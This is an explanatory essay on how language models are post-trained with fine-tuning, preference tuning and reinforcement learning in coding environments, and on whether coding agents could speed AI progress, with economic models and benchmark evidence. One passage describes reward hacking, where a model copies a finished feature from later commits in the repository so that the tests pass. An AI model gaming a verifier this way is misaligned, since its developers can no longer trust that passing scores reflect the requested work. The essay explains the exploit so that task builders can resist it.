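# Post-training work as the place where faster coding could speed up AI progress

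## How a language model is trained after pretraining

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after it has learned to predict text. It turns a program that can continue any document into one that answers questions, follows instructions and fixes software. Since 2024 the leading AI companies have mainly scaled up one form of it, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Building these tasks and scoring programs involves a lot of programming, so coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps) might speed up AI progress more here than in other parts of AI development.

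### The base model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, used to compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. In pretraining, the model processes a large corpus of web pages, papers and code, and at each step an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge about the world and programming, but it hasn't been trained to respond to users. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because questions often follow one another in texts such as exam papers.

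*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is an unusually complete public record of how a family of models was trained. It documents every stage, and the data and code were released with it. The models were pretrained on a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and worked questions, and then a stage on long documents. The paper counts both as part of making the base model. For the version with 32 billion weights, these three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, the processors used to train such models, while post-training took about nine days.

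### Examples, preferences and checkable answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts followed by good answers. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million such examples for their smaller reasoning model. Stronger models rather than people wrote most of the answers, including their long step-by-step reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation.

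Imitation works less well when no single answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives politeness, tone and creativity as examples. For these qualities, developers collect comparisons, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. In the classic method, a second network called the reward model learns from many of these judgments to score any answer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

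The Olmo team used DPO on 200,000 pairs of answers, more to improve reasoning than manners. The preferred answer in each pair came from a model with 32 billion weights, and the rejected one came from a much weaker model in the same family with 0.6 billion. Fine-tuning a development version of the smaller Olmo model on the preferred answers alone lowered its average score on a set of tests from 70.3 to 64.5. Training on the pairs raised it to 72.9, so the contrast between answers provided information that the preferred answers alone did not.

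The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a program decides whether the model succeeded. For a math problem, the Olmo team's program cleans up the model's final answer and uses a computer algebra package to compare it with a reference answer. For a coding problem, it runs test cases. The developers of the language model Mellum2 preferred such checks because a program could unambiguously verify the answer to every prompt in their set, so they did not need a reward model whose errors might overwhelm the training signal (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, keeps a stage that uses the older method, a reward model, for open-ended quality, where no such check exists. The boundary between the two methods is not sharp, since the Olmo team had another language model score general chat. In *What Broke & Why*,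 a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) summarizes the sequence by saying that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program teaches judgment.

The last stage uses far fewer prompts. The Olmo team's set had about 105,000, roughly a twentieth of the number of fine-tuning examples. But each prompt needs a way to score the model's output, and prompts for a coding agent also need an environment for the agent to work in.

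### One coding task, from prompt to score

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a common format for such tasks. All three authors work at Surge AI, a company that sells these tasks. A task starts from one commit, or saved state, of a repository, the folder that holds a software project and its history. For example, the project might be a library that reads calendar dates, and the prompt might ask for support for one more date format while keeping the existing ones working as before.

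The training system puts the repository into a container, a sealed-off bundle of operating system, files and tools, so that the model can run any command without damaging anything outside it. The container and the actions the model can take inside it make up the **environment**. A **task** is a prompt with a goal, set in an environment and paired with a **verifier**, the program or model that scores an attempt. Many people say "grader" instead of "verifier", and usage varies on where the environment ends and the task begins. Barber and Denain note these differences in an article for the research organization Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people at laboratories and at companies that build environments.

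The model opens files, edits one, runs the code, gets the output back as text, and keeps editing and running until it stops. One complete attempt is called a **rollout**. The verifier then runs unit tests, short programs that each check one behavior, on the repository as the model left it. The tests for the new date format failed on the original code and should now pass, while those for the old formats passed before and must still pass. The model has no access to the tests for the requested change, so it cannot write code to fit them.

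One attempt is not enough to learn from, so the system starts the same model from the same frozen state many times, say 64. The attempts diverge because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Suppose that four of them pass. In practice, the number of attempts varies widely. *SWE-World* (2026) used four per task, Mehta and colleagues used eight, and Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 or 128.

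### How the scores change the weights

To learn from 64 scores, the system needs a yardstick for what counts as a good one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict how well the model should do. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came out of the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024, takes the group's own average instead, and according to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) this saves both computing and memory. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its distance from the average in units of the group's spread:

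A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R is the attempt's score, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With four passes in 64 attempts, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. A passing attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.87, and a failing one about −0.26. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make each token the model wrote in an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a cap on the size of each update. It does not train on text from the environment, such as error messages. Every token the model wrote in a passing attempt has the same advantage, even in useless detours, so the method needs many attempts to distinguish the steps that help from those that don't.

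*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives a simpler formula for pass-or-fail scores, in which the advantage of a pass is the square root of the ratio of fails to passes. The table compares some values for groups of 64 with those from the variant the Olmo team used, which subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Passes in 64 attempts | GRPO: each pass | GRPO: each fail | No division: each pass | No division: each fail |
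|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +7.94 | −0.13 | +0.98 | −0.02 |
| 4 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 63 | +0.13 | −7.94 | +0.02 | −0.98 |
| 64 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

When only one of 64 attempts at a task passes, the standard GRPO formula reinforces that attempt very strongly. This helps if the model found a real solution, but *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* argues that it does harm when the model passed by luck. The Olmo team removed the formula's division by the standard deviation of the rewards because it gives too much weight to tasks that are much too hard or much too easy.

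The top and bottom rows matter most for anyone who builds tasks. If all 64 attempts pass, or all 64 fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the weights don't change, so the computing used for those attempts is wasted. For a task that the model solves with probability q, the probability that a group of G attempts all pass or all fail is q^G + (1 − q)^G. Mehta and colleagues calculate that 43% of their groups of eight produce no learning at a pass rate of 10%, and 66% at a pass rate of 5%. With groups of 64, the same formula gives about 0.1% and 4%, but each task requires eight times as many attempts.

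Another option is to give partial credit. Mehta and colleagues score each attempt by the share of requested checks it satisfies, so 3 out of 12 earns 0.25, and attempts in a group can be ranked even when none is a complete solution. An attempt that breaks even one test of existing behavior scores zero, however much of the new feature works, because the model could otherwise raise its score by breaking old functions to add new ones.

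Developers also select tasks by difficulty. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. They also worried that a task the model never passes might be impossible, unless another person had solved it without seeing the answer. A developer might also discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. For its smaller model, the Olmo team ran eight attempts on each prompt before training and discarded prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%.

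Any such selection of tasks becomes outdated as the model improves. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* notes that, as training goes on, the model passes a growing share of tasks on every attempt. The model also starts to pass some tasks that it always failed at first, and these replace the ones that have become too easy for a while. After that, the developers need new and harder tasks.

### Where tasks come from and how they go wrong

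A **data pipeline** is a chain of programs that gathers raw material, turns it into training data and discards what is unusable. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks. It starts with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Filters keep those that were accepted, come with an adequate description of the problem, and add or change tests. A language model then reads each project's files and writes installation instructions, and the pipeline builds a container and runs the tests before and after the original programmer's fix. The pipeline keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing that worked before has broken. The pull requests yielded 21,336 tasks, just under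 5% of the starting number.

A task can get through all of this and still be flawed. **Reward hacking** means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the verifier or the environment instead of doing the task. In the date-library example, the container might hold the project's full history, including commits made after the frozen one. A model can then find the finished feature in that history and copy it. All the tests pass, and the training update makes the model more likely to look for the answer next time. Barber and Denain cite this exploit, and their interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. Fixing such flaws takes repeated rounds of checking, much of it by people.

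### Three uses of one environment

An environment can be used for testing as well as for reinforcement learning. If a model attempts the same tasks while its weights stay fixed, the scores measure what it can do. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which sells a platform for building and sharing environments, describes a test as an environment used to measure performance but not to train. The software that runs a model on a set of tests and records its scores is called an **evaluation harness**. The Olmo team released one, OLMES, with its models. "Harness" alone often means only the tools, prompts and control loop through which an agent acts. Scores depend heavily on that loop, so Mehta and colleagues kept it fixed on each benchmark when they compared a model before and after training.

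Using the same kind of environment for training and testing risks training a model on the tasks it will be tested on. To avoid this, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) excluded every task from any repository that appears in its test benchmark, not just the matching tasks, even though this removed the popular projects that would have helped most. It kept 5,639 tasks from 1,667 repositories.

An environment can also produce examples for fine-tuning. A model attempts the tasks, the verifier picks out the successful attempts, and the same model or another is trained to imitate them. For part of its coding data, the Olmo team had an existing model write up to 16 answers per prompt and used test cases to filter them for correctness. Fine-tuning can use a single good attempt, whereas reinforcement learning needs a group of attempts whose scores differ. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories also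 keep the logs of old runs and use them in later midtraining. Most customers still buy environments for reinforcement learning. An employee of one company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that requests for this purpose outnumber those for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

### From mathematics to office work

Large-scale use of this training began in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. Mathematics was easy to start with because most problems need only an answer to compare against, not an environment. Coding environments built from repositories and tests followed, and then came copies of software used in ordinary work, such as spreadsheets, shopping sites, Slack and Salesforce. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. Kourabi and Patel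 describe environments that combine these, in which a model writing code receives a Slack message halfway through requesting a change to a feature. The tasks are also getting longer. SWE-Marathon, a coding benchmark from 2026, gives an agent up to ten hours to complete systems that experts estimate would take up to 400 hours to build.

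## The argument and what it means to be limited by labor or compute

The argument that coding agents speed up AI progress mainly through post-training has five premises:

1. Much recent progress in AI comes from post-training.
2. The main input to post-training research is people's work on environments, verifiers, evaluation harnesses and data.
3. This kind of research needs less compute than research on pretraining.
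4. Much of the work is coding, which coding agents speed up.
5. A speedup there carries through to overall progress.

The full argument rarely appears in print, and the closest statement comes from a skeptic. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, considers the idea that AI systems will soon build high-quality environments for themselves. He grants that this loop could make progress faster than exponential, much as automating AI research in general could. But he expects the effect to build gradually, without being very noticeable in overall progress.

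The five premises don't require a self-sustaining loop, because a weaker loop can still make AI progress faster than it would otherwise be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls acceleration self-sustaining when AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or compute. By the paper's rough calculation, this would take a 15% gain in research productivity for each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, and the recent gain has been about 9%.

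### Who accepts the premises and who disputes them

The usual evidence that post-training drives progress is OpenAI's record. Kourabi and Patel report that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so that post-training alone produced 18 months of gains. They also report that OpenAI was having trouble with pretraining at the time, so the case shows how much post-training can improve a model but not how much of the progress it usually accounts for. Beren Millidge argues more broadly in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. He names the switch to reinforcement learning with checkable answers as the main exception, and adds that it too depends on the datasets. He argues from experience in the field, and better data can mean better pretraining text as well as better tasks. Greenblatt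 thinks that better environments drove a substantial part of progress in late 2024 and 2025, but guesses that they aren't the most important factor.

Spending gives some support to the premise that people's work on environments is the main input. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* makes a stronger claim, that the tacit knowledge and experience of experts are the bottleneck to further AI progress. Mechanize's business is building environments, so it benefits if laboratories believe this.

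The premise about compute has the least direct support. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that some routes to better AI don't need compute-heavy experiments. His examples include small experiments, better software around the model, and data that improves as the model does. If compute is short, researchers will move to whichever route needs it least. Post-training could be such a route, but Davidson doesn't measure how much compute it takes.

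There is less dispute that much of the work is coding. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop with researchers from leading AI companies and outside experts. It lists building simulation environments and generating datasets among the tasks of research engineers, whose work is mainly coding. One participant from a leading company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could have made alone. The anecdote doesn't show how good those environments were. Greenblatt expected AI systems to help people build mediocre environments well before the systems could build good ones mostly by themselves.

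The sharpest disagreement is over whether faster coding speeds up AI progress overall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that it does. New ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI can now do much of that work. The essay also warns that people may not be able to review code as fast as AI writes it, which would make review the new bottleneck.

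In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed agrees that building environments is a major source of progress but draws the opposite conclusion. He cites Mechanize's account of its own work, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure in a model. If reinforcement learning improves models one fix at a time, faster coding produces more fixes but not general ability. Reed adds that for most work outside programming, nobody has recorded how the work is done or what counts as success, and a laboratory can learn this only by putting its models to use in the economy. He is arguing against the belief that automated research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field, so most of his objections don't rule out a speedup confined to coding and mathematics.

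Greenblatt doubts that better environments would push progress above its existing trend. He argues that steady progress has always consisted of hard-won advances that each looked huge to the people making them. Better environments may just maintain the usual rate of progress, which would otherwise have slowed down. On this view, a laboratory can owe much of its progress to environments without progressing any faster than before.

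### Marginal returns

Cunningham and colleagues define an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Research is **labor-limited** if 1% more labor would add more progress than 1% more compute, and **compute-limited** if the extra compute would add more. Both terms describe the effect of a small addition, so a laboratory that could do no AI research without computers might still gain more from 1% more labor than from 1% more compute.

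The Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics, is the simplest way to write this down:

progress = labor^a × compute^(1−a)

Labor is the amount of research work, compute is the computing available for experiments, and progress is the speed at which methods improve. All three equal 1 today. The exponent a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of progress with respect to labor, so research is labor-limited when a is above 0.5. With a = 0.55, 10% more labor raises progress by 5.4%, and 10% more compute raises it by 4.4%.

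The exponents in this formula stay the same whatever the ratio of labor to compute, so ten times as much labor multiplies progress by the same factor whether the laboratory has a thousand chips or a million. This assumption is reasonable for small changes, but doubtful if AI multiplies labor by a hundred while compute stays fixed.

### When labor runs far ahead of compute

The CES formula, short for constant elasticity of substitution, drops that restriction:

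progress = [b × compute^r + (1−b) × labor^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ

Here b sets the weight of compute, and σ is the **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs uses σ% more compute per worker.

When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes. A laboratory short of compute can compensate with more thought, for instance by designing experiments more carefully, and extra labor keeps increasing the speed of progress. When σ is below 1, they are complements. Additional researchers increasingly wait for the same machines, and the speed of progress approaches a ceiling. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The table gives the speed of progress when labor grows and compute stays fixed, with equal weights for the two inputs.

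| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labor ×4 | Labor ×10 | Labor ×100 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

σ makes a large difference in the right-hand columns, which is why people who argue about an intelligence explosion care so much about it. It makes less difference for the smaller speedups that matter here. With four times as much labor, progress is between 1.6 and 2.3 times as fast in every row.

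The formula is symmetric, so if compute grows far ahead of labor and σ is below 1, the research becomes labor-limited. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories grows two- to threefold. If laboratories' research compute has grown as fast as the stock of chips, research has been moving toward being limited by labor. Larger models work against this, because each experiment on them takes more compute.

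### Estimates for AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They gathered data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. They then checked how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

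They also tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models, which gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because the price of compute and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and laboratories bought so much more of it that wages made up a shrinking share of their spending, as a buyer would if one input could replace the other. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. If laboratories spent a growing share on such experiments even as the price climbed, they probably had no substitute for them.

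The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive.

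Other writers have borrowed a value or assumed one. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes σ = 1 for scientific research with AI, and notes that if scientists were harder to replace with compute, it might be worth investing more in them. In an article that Davidson discusses, Epoch AI used 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing. With equal weights, this limits AI research to about six times its present speed, however many brilliant researchers are added. Davidson considers any ceiling below ten times implausible and thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. His best argument is that if progress depended on experiments near the size of the largest models, it should have slowed down over the past ten years. The world's capacity for such experiments shrank in that time because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute.

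For post-training, which version applies depends on whether a laboratory can tell from low-compute runs on small models if a new environment or verifier is any good. If it can, the version with raw compute is closer to the truth. If only the largest model learns anything from a task, the version with large experiments applies, and extra labor helps much less.

### From faster staff to faster progress

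Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Greenblatt in April 2026, calculates the effect of faster labor on overall progress. The title refers to a claim about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview that drew on a survey of the company's staff. Greenblatt asks what the claim would imply if it meant a **serial labor acceleration** of four, which means that Anthropic would be equally well off without AI if everyone there worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

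He uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with an exponent of 0.55 for labor and leaves compute unchanged. Research then goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He estimates that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and the rest from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponent and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table repeats his calculation at both ends of the range.

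| Exponent for labor | Research speed at 4x acceleration | Overall progress at 4x acceleration | Acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.65 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The last column is the most sensitive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of roughly 40x, about ten times what it had observed. In Greenblatt's formula this corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, just below his range. But nobody outside the company knows whether the observed uplift of about 4x measures serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt doubted that the true acceleration was near 4x. His low-confidence guess was 1.55x, which in the same formula makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

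He distinguishes this measure from several others that are also called productivity. Growing the staff fourfold is worth much less than having the same people work four times as fast. Another measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This can exaggerate the gain, because people use AI for low-value jobs that they wouldn't otherwise have done. And if AI writes 90% of a company's code, its staff are still far from being ten times as fast.

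Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the reason. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. If coding is half of the work and becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed. An acceleration of 1.8 in Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.26 times as fast. So a tenfold speedup in coding turns into a gain of about a quarter.

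This result assumes that people keep the same mix of work. They might instead do more of whatever has become faster, for example by building ten rough environments and keeping the best one, and so gain more than the law allows. The share of work that AI speeds up may also grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large set of tasks that are all complements, some of which only people can do. That share shrinks by a fixed percentage for every 1% rise in the level of AI technology, so the limit on the speedup keeps rising. But some participants in the workshop described by Toner and colleagues expected people to keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI can't yet do. The workshop concluded that it would be hard to tell in advance which pattern holds, since either side can explain away early evidence against it.

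A similar limit applies between parts of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary components, where the total compute is the sum of what each needs and AI speeds up work on only one. As that component needs less compute, the other accounts for more of the total, and further gains shrink. They call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so such a spurt may start in post-training on checkable tasks.

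### Cost, scarcity and returns

People who call labor the bottleneck in post-training may mean that labor is a large cost, that it is scarce, or that more of it would lead to much more progress. The argument depends on the last claim, the only one about marginal returns.

A laboratory might pay contractors a billion dollars to write routine tasks and easily find more contractors to hire. If the model already passes most such tasks, spending another billion would improve it little. A few specialists in chip design might cost far less and improve the model a great deal, but be almost impossible to hire.

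Under certain conditions, though, we can infer returns from spending. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its research budget on people and the rest on compute. Then 1% more labor costs half as much as 1% more compute. If the laboratory has divided its budget well, the extra labor also adds half as much progress, since otherwise the laboratory could make more progress by moving money from one to the other. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, this means the exponent for labor equals labor's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the exponent near the bottom of Greenblatt's range.

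The share of spending that goes to labor understates what more labor would add when a laboratory can't find the people it wants at the going wage, because the laboratory then spends less on labor than it would like. Coding agents would be especially valuable in that case, because they could do work that the laboratory couldn't hire people to do. But they only relieve a shortage of the kind of work they do. If Mechanize is right that the scarce input is knowledge that experts have never written down, a laboratory with unlimited programming would still be short of that knowledge.

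A laboratory with a fixed budget can buy many simple tasks or fewer good ones, and Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that training on poor tasks wastes compute. Mechanize therefore predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their main models. The company has the same commercial interest here, but its reasoning follows if labor and compute are complements, meaning that the more compute a laboratory uses to train on each task, the more it gains from careful work on that task.

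## How much recent progress comes from post-training

A speed-up in AI progress in 2024 supports the argument's first premise, that much recent progress comes from post-training. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The highest score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which laboratories train by reinforcement learning (RL) to work through a problem before answering.

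### How firm the break in 2024 is

Epoch AI scored 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It fitted two connected straight lines to those scores, tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and chose April 8, 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. Two lines fit better than one even after a penalty for the extra parameters. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the 17 points many times, two lines still fit better in 80 to 90% of the samples, depending on the penalty. The change of pace is therefore probably real, although Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a curve that steepens gradually.

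The date is much less certain. The 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 19, 2024, and the interval for the speedup runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, after the breakpoint interval ends. The record had already jumped by then, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch AI dates to May 2024, scores five points above the best model of April. The record rose by only 1.5 points between March 2023 and April 2024, which also makes the later slope look steep.

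The timing of progress on another measure better fits the arrival of reasoning models. The research organization METR estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI found that progress on this measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. But laboratories changed many things that year, including their pretraining data, so timing alone isn't enough to separate the effects.

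### Models on the same base

Comparing models that share a base model tells us more, and Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 share one. GPT-4o scored 128.3 on Epoch AI's index at its release in May 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. That is a rise of 17.5 points a year, slightly faster than the industry-wide record rose. If Kourabi and Patel are right, OpenAI kept pace with the frontier for 15 months without a new base model.

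| Earlier model | Later model | Rise in index | Main reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | ten times the pretraining compute |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o1 | 12.5 | post-training |
| o1 | GPT-5 | 7.7 | post-training |
| Grok 3 | Grok 4 | 8.7 | post-training |

The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, and wider for GPT-4. The last row depends on Epoch AI's assumption, based on a slide from xAI's launch, that both Grok models had the same pretraining.

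Models said to share "the same base" may also differ in more than their post-training. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI feeds data from its various programs back into midtraining, which the Olmo team counts as part of making the base model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says there is some chance that o3 learned partly from the outputs of GPT-4.5, a model with far more pretraining. If so, some of o3's gain would come from GPT-4.5's pretraining.

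GPT-4.5 is the best-known case of a heavily pretrained model scoring below one that relied more on post-training. It very likely took more compute to train than GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet it scores 13 points lower. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

This doesn't mean pretraining had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how performance rises with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 is on or above that trend. But researchers had found much cheaper ways to improve models in other parts of training. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from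 Anthropic. OpenAI may therefore have turned to post-training because it was the cheapest way to improve models at the time, which can change.

Other companies' records fit the premise less well. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining, though they give no figures for those gains. They estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they think its post-training for Gemini 3 was still small compared with other laboratories'. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025. A little post-training compute can produce a large gain, so Google's division of compute doesn't show how much of its progress came from each stage. Still, if the estimates are right, a laboratory could take the lead without using much compute for RL.

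The division between pretraining and post-training gains is harder to see for models from 2026. *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* lists the model's architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. A participant in *GPT-5.5 released* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman confirmed the model to be "Spud", which had its own new pretraining run. If so, OpenAI's latest gains come from both stages.

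Even full disclosure might not let us assign a percentage of progress to each stage, because pretraining and post-training make each other more valuable. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. The gains from RL on GPT-4o thus depended on the pretraining that had made the model good enough to learn from it. The cases support a narrower version of the premise, that post-training raised scores quickly in 2024 and 2025 with the base model more or less fixed.

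### More compute, better algorithms or better tasks

These gains could have come from more RL compute, better algorithms, or better environments and data. The argument about coding agents depends mostly on how much came from environments and data, where its proponents expect people's work to matter most.

Kourabi and Patel attribute most of the progress to compute. Grok 4 seems to fit this view, because Epoch AI assumes it used about ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3, but xAI may have improved its tasks and methods at the same time. More of the same training also eventually stops helping. *BroRL* (2025) started from a model that had plateaued after 3,000 training steps. Further steps brought small gains and then a decline, while generating more attempts per prompt got the model improving again, and did so more efficiently.

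The choice among standard reinforcement learning (RL) algorithms seems to matter little. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a base model with each of six such algorithms on the same 2,000 math problems. For all six, the trained model's success rate on a single attempt was 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points below the base model's success rate with 256 attempts. Epoch AI cites other work in which better RL algorithms changed how steeply performance rose during training, so a test on this scale may miss some of their value.

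The clearest evidence that the choice of tasks matters comes from a toy setting. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with only 100 million weights on artificial arithmetic problems that took two to ten operations. They then ran the same RL algorithm on 200,000 samples each time, varying only the difficulty of the problems across four ranges. Problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, gave the best results. After training on these, the model could solve more problems beyond its pretraining range, including some with up to 20 operations. These gains vanished when the training problems were much easier or much harder.

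The evidence on real models is mostly informed opinion. Kourabi and Patel believe that access to purchased environments played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate how fast post-training methods improve. Without such an estimate, nobody outside the labs can tell how much of the gain came from better algorithms and tasks rather than from more compute.

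### Is algorithmic progress really progress in data?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder they call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that much of that remainder comes from data. His main evidence is Qwen3, whose architecture and training setup he considers practically identical to those of the much weaker Llama 2. He attributes the difference in performance almost entirely to Qwen3's data, which was more plentiful and much closer to what benchmarks measure. He counts RL environments as data too. To test his claim, he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

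*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such an experiment, which combined public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, data accounts for about two thirds of the total. But the gains overlapped. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold improvement, while the yearly figure for both changes together implies that the newest design on the newest data was about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair.

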